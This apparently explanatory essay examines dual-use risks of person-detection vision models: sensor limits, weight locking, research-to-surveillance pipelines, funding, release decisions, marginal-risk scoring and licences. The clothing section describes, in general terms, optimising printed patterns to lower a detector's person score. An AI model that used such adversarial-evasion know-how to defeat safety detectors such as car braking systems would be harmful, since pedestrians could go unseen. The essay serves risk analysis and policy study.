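Radar's value as a safeguard depends on how small and short-ranged the maker keeps the sensor. Radar measures distance and speed well but direction poorly. The smallest angle it can distinguish, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. A room sensor with a wavelength of 5 millimetres and a 2-centimetre antenna can separate two people who are both 3 metres away if they are about 75 centimetres apart, but at 50 metres they would have to be 12.5 metres apart. That resolution is enough to show that somebody is in a room, and a sensitive radar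 can pick up the breathing of a sleeping child in a parked car. Car radars use wider antennas and see much more detail. Radar also works in darkness and smoke, when cameras often fail, and can reveal a walker's gait from the movements of their limbs.

Radio tags separate safety from targeting by limiting detection to people who agree to wear them. A warehouse forklift can stop when a tagged worker comes near, but it cannot detect, and so cannot protect, anyone without a tag. In a warehouse with 200 workers, if each forgets the tag or lets its battery run out on one day in a hundred, two workers a day are unprotected on average, along with every visitor. The problem would be far worse on public roads, since a child who runs after a ball won't be wearing a tag. A tag also reveals its wearer's presence to anyone with a suitable receiver, so the signal should be weak and carry no permanent number.

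### An attacker with an older model

All these measures restrict a new product, and an attacker does not have to use it. The cost of getting a detector that works from the air is

the lowest of: unlocking the new model, adapting an older public one, or training from scratch.

Locking a new model makes only that model harder to adapt, so an attacker can use a public detector instead. In Kim and colleagues' forest tests, adapting four public detectors took between 0.4 and 8 hours on one graphics card. Even if unlocking a new model took 1,000 hours, an attacker would still need at most 8. Henderson and colleagues object that restrictions on access fail if one equally capable model is openly available, and the same objection applies to their own method.

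A lock could still deny an attacker the new model's advantage over public ones. For finding people, that advantage may be small. In those forest tests, public detectors without any adaptation came within 8 to 12 points of the best specially trained one. The case for locking weights would be stronger for an ability no public model has yet, such as reliably recognizing one person from several kilometres away. Even then, the lock would have to withstand attacks that have defeated most earlier locks.

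Limiting a device's sensors or outputs can keep it from adding to an attacker's capabilities, although the attacker can still buy a camera and download YOLO. This matters most for surveillance in the wider sense, because software is easy to copy but cameras in 500 flats are expensive and conspicuous to install. If a landlord fits cameras that output only a head count, one software update could turn them into a network that recognises the tenants. Thermal arrays fitted to control the heating can't be converted this way, even with the best public model.

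Closed devices can also protect a model that is better than the public ones. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work that ties a model's secret key to the physical fingerprint of one device, so that a copy will not run on another. They also trained models to work only on images with a faint added mark. On one dataset of digit images, accuracy was 98.5% on marked images and averaged 13% on everything else they tried. A car's camera could add such a mark before the image reaches the detector. Anyone who learned the mark could add it too, and Wang and colleagues did not examine how hard it would be to forge. Both methods help only while the maker keeps the weights and the keys inside the device.

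### Clothing that hides people from detectors

People who do not want a machine to find them can also try to defeat the detector. Researchers have designed printed patterns for this by keeping the detector's weights fixed and adjusting the pattern's colours until the "person" score falls. To work on a moving body, the pattern has to lower the score at many distances, angles and light levels. Such prints have hidden wearers from some detectors in demonstrations, though a pattern made for one detector often works less well against another.

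A printed pattern that hides someone from a drone by disrupting the features its detector relies on may also hide them from a car. The two detectors may use the same weights, or different weights trained on the same public photographs, and would then rely on similar features.

The car may be easier to fool than the drone. At 100 metres, a drone's 4K camera records a shirt half a metre wide as about 13 pixels across, so most of the pattern blurs away. From directly overhead, the front of the shirt is out of sight. A car's camera that is 1,920 pixels wide, with a 60-degree view, records the same shirt at 20 metres as about 42 pixels across. The wearer could therefore lose some protection from cars without gaining much against drones. The pattern also would not fool a human pilot, who might notice a garish print sooner than a brown jacket.

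A printed pattern can hide its wearer from a drone but not from a car if the car has a lower detection threshold. For example, if the pattern lowers the detection score from 0.9 to 0.2, a drone that acts above 0.5 would ignore the wearer, while a car with a threshold below 0.2 would still brake. But carmakers set their thresholds higher than the safest value to avoid needless stops, and they don't publish them, so a wearer cannot know whether a score of 0.2 is enough to make a car brake. Radar may also help the car detect the wearer, since a printed pattern does not change the radar echo.

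Crash tests support part of this worry. In Kidd and Spivey's night-time trials, reflective strips meant to make people easier to see defeated the braking systems of two of the three cars. Clothing alone can therefore defeat a braking system on sale to the public, even one that uses more than a detection model. Kidd and Spivey did not test a print designed against drones, so their trials do not show whether one would do the same. Testers could find out by dressing the mannequin from the American braking standard in such a print and repeating the runs by day and night.

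## How civilian vision research reaches surveillance and military users

University and company researchers publish most of their work on recognising people, so surveillance companies and armies can read it as easily as carmakers can. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature* in 2025) used patents to trace where that work goes.

### From papers to patents

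The team collected more than 19,000 papers presented between 1990 and 2020 at CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them.

Six team members read 100 of the papers, all from 2010 or later, along with one citing patent for each. They sorted every document by the most personal kind of data its technology extracts.

| Data extracted | Papers | Patents |
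|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Places people use, such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other personal traces, such as preferences | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified, such as "objects" or "images" | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents. Samples of 100 are small, so either total could be six or seven points off by chance.

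A computer searched all the patents in the collection for 57 words and phrases, including "surveillance", "prisoner", "face", "pedestrian" and "street", and any patent containing one of them counted as a surveillance patent. Surveillance patents cited 50% of the 664 papers from the 1990s that any patent had cited, or about 330 papers. For the 2010s, they cited 79% of 2,327 papers, or about 1,840, more than five times as many.

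The fivefold rise is in the number of papers that surveillance patents cite, not in the number of patents. Most of it comes from growth in the number of papers cited by any patent, which rose 3.5-fold. The share of those papers cited by surveillance patents also rose from 50%, by a factor of 1.6, and the two increases multiply.

Kalluri and colleagues argue that a few rogue laboratories cannot explain these numbers. Of the institutions with at least ten papers cited in patents, 74% had most of those papers cited in surveillance patents. The same was true of 83% of countries. According to Trinity College Dublin, where one of the study's leaders works, the institutions with the most such papers were Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT.

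### People as "objects"

Kalluri and colleagues noticed that many documents treat people as one kind of "object". One patent refers to "objects such as people and vehicles". A paper on classifying objects never mentions people in its text, but its first figure lists the classes "person", "people" and "person sitting" in tiny print. They argue that this wording hides surveillance from outsiders and lets researchers avoid thinking about it. Myra Cheng, one of Kalluri's co-authors, calls the practice "dehumanizing people quite literally" in 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*.

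Researchers also have an innocent reason to write "object": a detector finds a dog, a car and a pedestrian by the same steps, so the word is accurate. Redmon used it this way while worrying openly about surveillance. Whatever the motive, the habit means that an ethics board or export official who searches abstracts for "person" or "human" will miss some of the relevant papers.

### What counts as surveillance

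Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance as gathering or attending to data that can be connected to other people. By that definition, every car that automatically brakes for pedestrians carries out surveillance. A patent on automatic braking would almost certainly contain the word "pedestrian", so the team's keyword search would count it. The preprint's word list also includes "man", "office" and "hand", so a patent might be counted because it contains the phrase "on the other hand". The team checked ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words such as "store", but this check assessed whether the technology concerned people or the places they use, not whether it harmed anyone.

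The 90% therefore measures how much of this research concerns people. A detector that protects pedestrians counts toward the figure as much as one that follows protesters. The preprint uses "targeting" to mean extracting data about people, which is even broader than singling a person out for surveillance and includes counting shoppers.

The headline of Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* adds that "Most computer-vision research is for spying on people", which goes well beyond the study. The press release under it states only that most of the focus is on detecting humans. It also quotes Jathan Sadowski, whose commentary Nature published with the study. He agreed with the authors that there is an "intimate relationship" between academic research and surveillance by the military, police and companies.

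The paper justifies its broad definition by citing scholars who argue that people become afraid and censor themselves as soon as somebody could be monitoring them, whether or not anyone is, and by predicting that others will find new uses for the data. Co-author Luca Soldaini told 404 Media that self-driving cars record pedestrians without their consent, and that police have asked for such footage.

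A car that discarded its pictures after braking would avoid Soldaini's problem. The team searched the 200 documents for designs that keep data entirely under the control of the person it describes, and found none. This finding is more relevant than the 90% figure to whether safety can be separated from targeting, but it is still weak evidence because papers about algorithms rarely discuss storage.

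*Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022) gives a much lower figure. It used software to identify the tasks in about 260,000 English-language computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019, and found that 5.5% concerned the visual surveillance of people. It counted six tasks: face recognition, action recognition, emotion recognition, re-identification, crowd counting, and detecting attempts to fool face recognition. It excluded general-purpose work such as object detection, which was far more common, though it notes that progress there could also improve surveillance.

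Whether person detection counts depends on what a paper calls it. Acharya and colleagues count "person detection", which they group with re-identification, but they don't list "pedestrian detection", even though the two phrases can describe the same detector.

The studies also sample different papers, since Kalluri and colleagues hand-coded only papers that patents cite. Roughly, the 5.5% covers research whose stated task is watching people, while the 90% covers research that somebody could use for it. Neither figure measures how much of the research has been used harmfully. A patent may cite a paper only as background, and many patents never become products. Kalluri and colleagues' word list also mixes "army" and "combat" with "advertisement", so their totals don't separate military use from other uses.

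Re-identification was among the fastest-growing of the six tasks, rising from 150 papers in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019. Researchers at Chinese institutions produced 56% of the papers over those years. Acharya and colleagues point out that the most cited re-identification paper of 2019, *Bag of Tricks*, attributes most of the progress to general methods for training neural networks. Someone who refused to work on re-identification and improved those methods instead would still have contributed to its progress.

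### What car engineers in Germany expected

Patents record a connection between civilian research and surveillance or military use only after somebody has made it. In *Vision or Threat*, Schwartz, Guntrum and Reuter (2022) asked people doing civilian research whether they foresaw such a connection. Between July and December 2020, they interviewed 25 developers, researchers and others who worked on autonomous driving, all but one of whom lived in Germany.

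The researchers also counted how many interviewees thought each component could move from cars to military systems. Twelve named sensors, five named algorithms and three named AI. Eleven named environmental perception, which means working out from sensor data what surrounds the car, including people. One interviewee, who designs perception algorithms, was "pretty sure" that others could use almost everything the team did, including "person classification or tracking over time".

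Fifteen of the 25 had already thought about dual use in general, but seven of those had given it little or no thought in their own work. Many worked on such a small part of the car that a military use seemed remote. Ten thought that their research could reach the military, and that to some extent it already had. One saw no point in holding back, since others would develop the same technology anyway.

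The interviewees' employers did little to prompt them to think about dual use. Fourteen interviewees said their organisation had compliance guidelines and nine did not know whether theirs did, but having guidelines seemed to make no difference to awareness of dual use. Only nine discussed dual use with colleagues. One had never come across a funding application with a question about it.

Schwartz and colleagues approached 72 people, and those who agreed to talk may have been more interested in the subject than the rest. The interviews took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which has probably made military uses harder to overlook. Hardly any interviewees worked with the armed forces, and most found it difficult to judge what armies were developing. Their answers are useful evidence of how engineers think about dual use, but they don't show that any component has passed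 from civilian research to the military.

### Reusing code, weights and data

Armies and surveillance companies can benefit from civilian research without relying on patents. They can download the code, weights or data, fund the work, or hire the people who did it. For research on recognising people, the best evidence of reuse involves software in the military case and data in the surveillance case.

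The military evidence comes mainly from Ukraine, where engineers retrain public vision models and one company says its kit, trained on open data, recognises infantry. Published military research is mostly about vehicles. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), for example, examines whether armies still need large military datasets, given that models trained on civilian pictures may do poorly on military ones. The researchers ran six versions of YOLO and two of DETR, another family of public detectors, on a new European set of military images.

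*Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (2024) uses a public YOLO model to represent what China's armed forces would use, on the reasoning that researchers publish the best models immediately, so no state is likely to have better ones. This is an assumption, since nobody observed the Chinese military using the model. It also doesn't account for what an army can gain by training a public model on its own recordings, as Ukraine does.

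Military researchers also use civilian datasets. *AutoDetect* (2025) studies how to detect training images that an enemy has tampered with. Because large public military datasets are scarce, its experiments use COCO and VOC, two standard civilian collections, alongside a purpose-built set of only 1,456 images. COCO includes many people, but the purpose-built set covers only civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, so the study is not evidence that anyone is training a weapon to find people.

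The evidence on surveillance is firmer, since companies that supplied facial recognition to Chinese police used DukeMTMC, the footage of students, in their research.

### Money and jobs

Military and intelligence funding for research on recognising people is well documented. The US Navy helped to pay for YOLO, the US Army for DukeMTMC, and US intelligence agencies for BRIAR. A grant shows that the funder was interested in the research, but the funder may not be the main beneficiary, since anyone could download YOLO.

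Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, listed 469 companies and research institutes that had sponsored the three main computer vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They searched company websites, news reports and databases for military or surveillance work and found it for 44% of the sponsors. These included 136 with military ties and another 70 with ties only to surveillance. About 30% of the sponsors with ties did not advertise them.

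The 44% describes the sponsors' business, which may have little to do with the research at the conference. A conglomerate with one military product counts as much as an arms maker. Sponsoring the European conference in 2020 cost only £5,000 to £17,500, so a single sponsor probably could not steer the field. Garcia and Katirai acknowledge that their correlational data cannot establish causation.

One of their case studies shows more concretely what a sponsor can get. At the same 2020 conference, organisers ran a contest to make face recognition less biased by gender and skin colour. AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company, labelled the pictures and put up €2,000 in prizes. The contest attracted 151 participants and more than 1,800 submissions. Garcia and Katirai argue that a company whose systems monitor Palestinians has its own reasons to want fewer errors on non-white faces. For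 a small sum, AnyVision got many researchers to work on a problem that mattered to its business, although Garcia and Katirai do not show that it adopted any of the solutions. The case involves face recognition, so it is evidence about identifying people rather than detecting them.

Military funding can support civilian safety. NATO, for example, has funded research on finding landmines, whose victims are overwhelmingly civilians, but an army could use the same methods to clear a path for an advance.

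People who change jobs take their knowledge with them. Schwartz and colleagues mention movement between civilian and military employers as one way armies acquire civilian know-how, but they give no example involving human detection. The nearest case is Skydio, though there the whole company moved from consumer to military customers. Its engineers could bring years of experience in visual tracking, including whatever they had never published. Withholding code and weights does not stop knowledge from spreading this way.

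## What researchers should release, and on what terms

A laboratory can choose which code, weights and data to publish, though it cannot stop its engineers from taking what they know to a new employer. Once it has published a file, nobody can recall the copies.

### The case for publishing

Open release lets outsiders find mistakes. Venkat and Anjali could spot the duplicated images in the HERIDAL rescue dataset only because the training and test images were both public. Closed products are harder to check. Kidd and Spivey had to guess why reflective strips defeated two braking systems because they could not inspect the carmakers' software.

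*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes further benefits of letting anyone obtain a model's weights. It covers large general-purpose models such as CLIP, which some re-identification systems build on. Researchers who have the weights can repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Users can also run an open model on their own computers, so a mountain rescue team can process drone footage where there is no network, and a care home can detect falls without sending video of its residents to a company.

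Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that develop, host or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, but the paper also lists limits to these benefits. For example, auditors cannot tell from the weights alone whether a model was trained on its own test images, so they need the data as well.

Open models also make rescue tools easier to build. Adapting a public detector to forest photographs took Kim and colleagues at most eight hours on one graphics card. A volunteer group could manage that, but it could hardly collect and label a general dataset like COCO by itself.

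Secrecy would also do little to keep person detection from armies and large companies, which can train their own models. It would mostly cut off small firms, rescue groups and researchers who study failures. Ukraine's engineers, who build partly on open-source software, would also lose time and money, but this supports openness only if one thinks their cause is just.

### The case for holding back

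The same low cost also helps people with worse aims. Righetti and Boulanin note that the Islamic State and other armed groups have used commercial drones and open-source ground-control software for almost a decade. ROS, an open software toolkit built for civilian robots, now has a military branch called ROS-M. Righetti and Boulanin argue that only a few well-resourced actors can build nuclear or biological weapons, while a makeshift mobile weapon is within reach of "any motivated individual or group". The second claim is probably too strong for autonomous weapons, since Smith spent many months on a drone that barely flew, but it is closer to the truth for a group that can buy a working drone.

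Publication is also irreversible, which is why, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), checks before release matter so much. Kapoor and colleagues explain that a developer can ask a website to stop distributing a model, but people who already have it can keep it and pass it on. Meta tried to limit its first LLaMA language model to approved researchers in 2023, but users soon shared the weights through peer-to-peer networks. Redmon's detector stayed in circulation after his departure, and researchers were still using DukeMTMC seven years after Duke took it down.

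A developer who is unsure can publish later but cannot undo publication, which favours some delay when a capability is new. But if a better detector would save ten lost hikers a year, holding it back for six months would mean about five deaths that it could have prevented.

### Marginal risk

How much harm a release can do depends on what people can already do without it. Marginal risk is the difference:

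marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the model − expected harm if the developer does not.

Kapoor and colleagues divide the estimate into six steps. The analyst names the threat and who might carry it out, describes the existing risk, and then describes the existing defences. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily new defences could counter it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

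They worked through two cases and got different answers. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. That was in early 2024, and AI has since become far better at finding flaws, so the answer may no longer hold. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but once a user had fine-tuned an open model to depict a specific person, making more images took little skill.

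A new standard person detector resembles the first case. In the forest tests, public detectors scored up to 58 for people without adaptation. If a laboratory releases one that scores 60, an attacker gains only two points. He may gain nothing if the old detector was already good enough for him, as it would be if he accepts any victim.

An aerial re-identification model is more like the second case, because it singles out a particular person and the public alternatives are weak. In the hardest published test, the best system ranked the right person first in about 41% of air-to-ground searches. Suppose a new model raised this to 80%, and an operator had to find the same person three times in a row to follow her across a city. If the searches are independent, nearly doubling the accuracy of each one raises the operator's chance of following her about sevenfold, from 0.41³ ≈ 7% to 0.8³ ≈ 51%.

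The gap is smaller if a human checks the results. The winner of the original contest already had the right person among its first ten results in about three quarters of searches, so an operator who checked all ten would find the person three times in a row about 42% of the time (0.75³). The new model would therefore help someone hunting one person less than it would help a police force that wants to follow thousands, because the force would not have enough staff to check every list.

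Marginal risk is hard to measure. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations of open models still do not compare them systematically with existing tools. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts by estimating the baseline from historical frequencies and case studies. Almost no such record exists for drones that find and attack people without a pilot, because the reported killings in Libya and near Bakhmut remain unconfirmed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

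The method also understates cumulative risk when many laboratories use it. If 13 papers each raise re-identification accuracy by three points, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, although together they raise accuracy from 41% to 80%. One remedy is to compare a release with what was available two or three years earlier as well as with last month's best model. A laboratory should also estimate how soon someone else will publish an equivalent. If a rival is six months behind, withholding the model prevents at most six months of additional harm.

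### Righetti and Boulanin's method

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not enough to decide whether to publish, because it does not weigh the benefits against the risk. Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, and Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, offer a procedure that includes both. Their January 2026 paper is for roboticists, who they think have little guidance specific to their field.

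The procedure starts with the likelihood of misuse, which depends partly on the work's maturity, subject and form of publication. A theoretical paper takes much more effort to misuse than a tested software package, and research on drone swarms offers more opportunities for misuse than research on surgical robots. Code in an open repository is easier to reuse than an article behind a paywall or a compiled library that exposes only a few functions, though even public code can be hard to use without documentation. In both maturity and form of publication, YOLO was about as easy to misuse as research gets, since a newcomer could run it with five commands.

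Researchers judge severity by who or what would suffer, whether the harm would be a single local event or recur on a large scale, and whether the misuse would cause it directly. They then rank likelihood and severity each from 1 to 3 and multiply the two.

| Likelihood | Low severity (1) | Medium severity (2) | High severity (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1) | 1, low risk | 2, low risk | 3, medium risk |
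| Medium (2) | 2, low risk | 4, medium risk | 6, high risk |
| High (3) | 3, medium risk | 6, high risk | 9, high risk |

Righetti and Boulanin present this matrix only as an example, and its labels are slightly inconsistent. In the note beneath it, they classify a score of 3 as low risk and list 6 as both medium and high. Scores of 3 and 6 fill four of the nine cells. Multiplying ranks also hides differences in scale, since an unlikely massacre and a likely nuisance both score 3.

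After scoring the risk, researchers can accept it and publish, avoid it by pausing the work or not publishing, reduce it, or transfer it by alerting colleagues or a government that may be better placed to act. Righetti and Boulanin also want researchers to weigh the risk against benefits such as faster science and better health. They admit that this judgment is partly subjective, so they recommend involving people with different interests and publishing the reasons.

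Researchers who decide to reduce the risk have many options between full openness and secrecy. Besides the limited versions, technical safeguards, licences and controlled access mentioned earlier, Righetti and Boulanin suggest leaving out problematic details, as one team did when it described how drug-discovery software could be misused. Differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of noise to data or results, can protect people whose records are in a dataset. A developer can also publish in stages and watch for misuse before each new release, as OpenAI did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Staging would work less well for a person detector that people run on their own computers, because its developer would see almost none of the misuse.

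### The four-part roadmap

Righetti and Boulanin want the field to adopt four practices, starting with education. Most technical universities do not teach students about dual use, and those that offer ethics classes often keep them apart from engineering. Righetti and Boulanin would discuss misuse in core robotics courses, while students are designing a particular system. Schwartz and colleagues' interviews with car engineers support this, since many of the engineers had thought about dual use in general but not in their own work.

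The second practice is to reward risk assessment. Funders could require an assessment, and journals could treat a serious one as a scientific contribution. Awards for good assessments would be easier to start, because the whole field would not have to agree.

Third, the field would moderate the spread of high-risk material. Preprint servers for biology and medicine already screen papers for biosecurity risks, and robotics could do something similar before papers appear online. Repositories could ask people requesting certain code or data to prove who they are and state how they intend to use it, as gene synthesis companies already do. Professional societies would define risk levels, so that low-risk work faced no extra requirements and mainstream venues excluded unacceptable work. Righetti and Boulanin also want somebody to record real cases of misuse, which would help supply the baseline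 that marginal risk calculations lack.

The fourth practice is to define red lines. Boston Dynamics and five other robotics organisations have called for rules on arming general-purpose robots, but Righetti and Boulanin consider such efforts very narrow. They suggest that laboratories write their own terms of use, which would give them grounds to sue or blacklist anyone who breaks the terms, withdraw their access, or refuse them software updates. These measures suit a robot that needs updates from its maker, but refusing updates is little threat to someone who has a detector's weights, which keep working without them.

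Righetti and Boulanin write that closing laboratories' work unilaterally or indiscriminately would be "a very damaging response" to these risks, and that open publications, software and teaching materials should remain available. They also warn that companies, laboratories or governments might use screening and gated access as an excuse to keep their own research secret, so the rules would have to be clear and come from the community as a whole. The distinction between high-risk and ordinary work matters for person detection because a rule that covered every paper on finding people would restrict research on automatic braking and rescue along with research on following individuals.

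### What conferences ask

Conferences have begun to ask for some of this. In 2020 NeurIPS asked authors for statements on the wider consequences of their work, which prompted Redmon's exchange with other researchers. That request is now part of a checklist. The version that Kim and colleagues completed in 2026 has 16 questions. The tenth is whether the paper discusses both good and bad effects on society. The eleventh is whether it describes safeguards for any release of data or models with a high risk of misuse. The guidance lists options such as restricting access, requiring users to follow guidelines, or adding safety filters.

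Authors can answer that a question does not apply, and under the guidance they need not trace remote consequences. For example, someone who invents a general method for training neural networks need not mention that it could help people make deepfakes faster. A general-purpose detector is a less clear case, because its developers may not intend any particular use but can easily foresee several.

CVPR adapted the NeurIPS guidelines in 2022 and strongly encouraged authors to discuss the consequences of their work. In 2026, it still only "urged" authors to consult the ethics guidelines, while warning that it might reject papers that broke its submission policies, such as the eight-page limit.

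The 2026 guidelines of ECCV, the European computer vision conference, are more specific. They cover methods that could be used in weapons or to develop or extend harmful surveillance. If a paper could do significant harm, its authors should discuss this and suggest remedies, such as gated release. When a questionable application is incidental to a method, authors should replace it with a harmless one. The guidelines give the extreme example of classifying birds instead of people's ethnicity. Reviewers can refer a paper to an ethics committee, but the organisers expect to reject papers on these grounds only in exceptional circumstances.

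ECCV also tells authors not to use the re-identification version of the withdrawn Duke recordings. A reviewer can check whether a paper follows this rule in a minute, which isn't possible for the question about weapons. The rule does not bind other venues.

ECCV's organisers acknowledge that most vision papers present general methods, and that harm is hard to attribute to any one paper because it often comes from the combined progress of many. Conference review can also come too late, because researchers often put a paper and its code online beforehand, and a rejection cannot then keep the work private. Righetti and Boulanin suggest screening by preprint servers, which would come earlier, but authors could still upload the code somewhere else.

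### The terms of the main models

The terms of widely used detection and segmentation models vary from no restriction at all to a ban on military use. (A segmentation model outlines an object pixel by pixel instead of drawing a box around it.)

| Model | Who can get the weights from the developer | Limits on military or surveillance use |
|---|---|---|
| GLIP | Anyone | None (MIT licence) |
| GroundingDINO, OmDet-Turbo, OWLv2 | Anyone | None (Apache 2.0 licence) |
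| Ultralytics YOLO26 | Anyone, under an open-source or a paid licence | Policy bans repressive surveillance; company reviews military customers |
| SAM 3 | People whose request Meta approves | Licence bans military, weapons and espionage uses |

Ultralytics, which publishes the current YOLO models and reports more than 250 million downloads, bans surveillance for repression or unlawful targeting. It does not ban military use, but it reviews military projects, police systems that identify or track individuals, and large-scale surveillance before signing a commercial contract.

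That review applies only to paying customers. Everyone else uses the models under the AGPL, an open-source licence that requires people who distribute the software to share their source code. A law-abiding arms maker that wants to sell a product and keep its code secret therefore needs a commercial licence and has to pass the review. Ultralytics' *Terms of Service & User Agreement* extends the policy to open-source users, but provides that the model's own licence prevails if the two conflict. Since the AGPL affirms an unlimited right to run the unmodified program, an open-source user could argue that the policy does not bind them.

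Meta's *SAM License* (2025) is stricter about military use. It covers SAM 3, which finds and outlines every example of whatever the user names, including people. The license bars using the model for activities subject to US arms-trade regulations, or for end uses that trade controls prohibit, "including those related to military or warfare purposes". Because the ban refers to trade controls, a lawyer could argue that it covers only military uses that those rules already forbid. A broad reading would also stop an army medic from using SAM 3 to look for wounded soldiers. Meta's *DINOv3 License*, which covers a general image encoder, has the same clause.

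The two companies therefore allow different uses. A defence contractor could get approval from Ultralytics for a use that Meta's licence appears to ban. Meta's clause names espionage but not surveillance in general, so a police force that tracks people lawfully seems free to use SAM 3, whereas Ultralytics would review the same project.

### How well gated access works

Users must request access from Meta before downloading SAM 3's weights from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that applicants share at least their username and email address, and that developers can ask for more. An email address is weak proof of identity, so how well a gate screens applicants depends on what else the developer checks.

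Gates can also shut out people with legitimate purposes. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, hallowheart, a user from the Harbin Institute of Technology, reported that Meta had refused a request to use SAM 3 for research on robot arms. The university has been on a US trade blacklist since 2020, which may be the reason. In *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*, cgjiahui wrote that Meta had refused access for academic research that uses drone images to study cities, and had given no reason. Meta may have had good grounds in both cases, but applicants cannot correct a mistake if they are not told why they were refused.

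A refused applicant may be able to get the model elsewhere. Meta's licence allows anyone who has SAM 3 to pass it on under the same terms and does not require them to check who receives it. For example, mlx-community hosts a converted copy, *sam3-8bit*, on another page. Gated access works better when the developer forbids redistribution and has few recipients. IARPA's tight control of the BRIAR recordings is closer to this.

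### ForestBelongings

Kim and colleagues combined several of these precautions when they released their forest photographs. They published 31,897 images of clothes, bags and other belongings, along with their experiment code, but no trained model. People who appear in the images consented to their use in AI research, and the team blurred visible faces and recorded no names or demographic details. The licence, CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, allows non-commercial use by anyone who credits the source and shares adapted versions on the same terms. The team also lists harmful uses, including autonomous lethal weapons, surveillance of individuals and attempts to identify the people shown. The team calls these uses "prohibited" in a heading but only "discouraged" in the text below it.

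Withholding the trained model would delay someone determined to misuse it by less than a day, because the training settings and code are public and the original detectors are free to download. Blurring faces is worth doing because it protects the people in the photographs, but it does not protect people a detector might later find. A statement discouraging a use has no legal force, and the Creative Commons licence does not ban use in weapons or surveillance.

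The non-commercial condition may even restrict rescue companies more than armies. Creative Commons defines non-commercial use as use not primarily intended for commercial advantage or payment. An army training a detector for its own drones sells nothing, so it could argue that the licence allows this. A small company that wanted to sell a rescue drone would need permission.

The content of the ForestBelongings photographs limits the risk most. Only 254 of the 39,831 marked objects are people, whom the team filmed by accident, so the dataset would teach a detector very little about finding people. The same institute's ForestPersons dataset deserves more scrutiny because it has the same licence but consists of pictures of people. Releasing ForestBelongings seems like a good decision, mainly because it helps rescuers much more than attackers.

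### Whether licences stop anyone

A licence can influence companies and universities that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. It also gives a developer a reason to refuse support and a hosting site a reason to remove a copy, but it will not deter someone who is planning a murder.

To enforce a licence's ban on weapons use, a developer first has to learn that someone has broken it, which is difficult when the model runs inside a drone. The developer then has to show that the weights are its own, even though the user may have fine-tuned them, and find a defendant within reach of a court. Even when investigators can read the software, as they could after the Zaporizhzhia strike, a Californian court can do little about a Russian military unit. The remedies are also weak. If a user breaks the SAM licence, Meta can end it, and the user must then delete the model. Ultralytics also reserves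 the right to seek damages and court orders.

It is unclear whether any company has successfully enforced such a ban. Ultralytics describes how it would respond to violations but gives no example of a licence it has ended. The best-known test involves language models. The policy for Llama 4, as reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, prohibits military and warfare uses. Righetti and Boulanin cite reports that both the American and the Chinese military have used Llama models. Meta announced in November 2024 that American defence agencies could use Llama. The Chinese researchers had no such permission but built on the model anyway, and Meta had little means of enforcing the ban against them.

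### Rating four releases

Righetti and Boulanin's matrix can help compare releases in person detection, as long as the rater decides whether to count all misuse or only the misuse the release would add. In the illustrative ratings below, the first score is based on the likelihood that somebody will misuse the work, and the second on the likelihood of misuse that would not have happened without it. Severity is the same in both.

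| Release | Severity | Likelihood of any misuse | Score | Likelihood of added misuse | Marginal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General detector weights | 2 | 3 | 6, high | 1 | 2, low |
| Rescue dataset | 2 | 2 | 4, medium | 1 | 2, low |
| Aerial re-identification model | 3 | 2 | 6, high | 2 | 6, high |
| Software that detects and approaches people | 3 | 3 | 9, high | 2 | 6, high |

Somebody will almost certainly misuse a popular detector, but nearly all of the people who do could have used an older one. A score that counts all misuse would justify drastic measures, while the marginal score, which counts only the misuse added by the new detector, would justify none. The marginal score is the better guide because withholding the detector would deprive rescuers and carmakers of an improvement without hindering attackers much. Severity is rated 2 because a weapon needs several other functions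 as well. A rater who thinks mainly of weapons might raise it to 3, since the detector could contribute to deaths, but the marginal score would then be only 3, so publishing the detector openly would still seem reasonable.

The rating of a rescue dataset depends on what it shows. ForestBelongings on its own might score 1. The first large collection of motionless people in earth-coloured clothes, filmed from above, could score 6, from a severity of 3 and a marginal likelihood of 2. It would help a drone find both an unconscious walker and a hiding soldier. A mountain rescuer and a soldier's family could both read the matrix correctly and still reasonably disagree about publishing it. One compromise is to give rescue organisations and researchers gated access to the images and publish the test results openly.

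Raters would probably disagree most about the aerial re-identification model. Someone who knows that the methods and starting models are already public might give it a marginal likelihood of 1, for a score of 3, which Righetti and Boulanin label both low and medium. Someone from a persecuted minority might give it a likelihood of 3, for a score of 9, because a government has an obvious reason to use it. The case for openness is also weaker than for a detector, since neither braking nor most mountain searches need re-identification. The developers could publish their method and its failures but give the weights only to researchers who agree to test them and not pass them on. Others could eventually reproduce the model from the paper, so restricting the weights would delay misuse but not prevent it.

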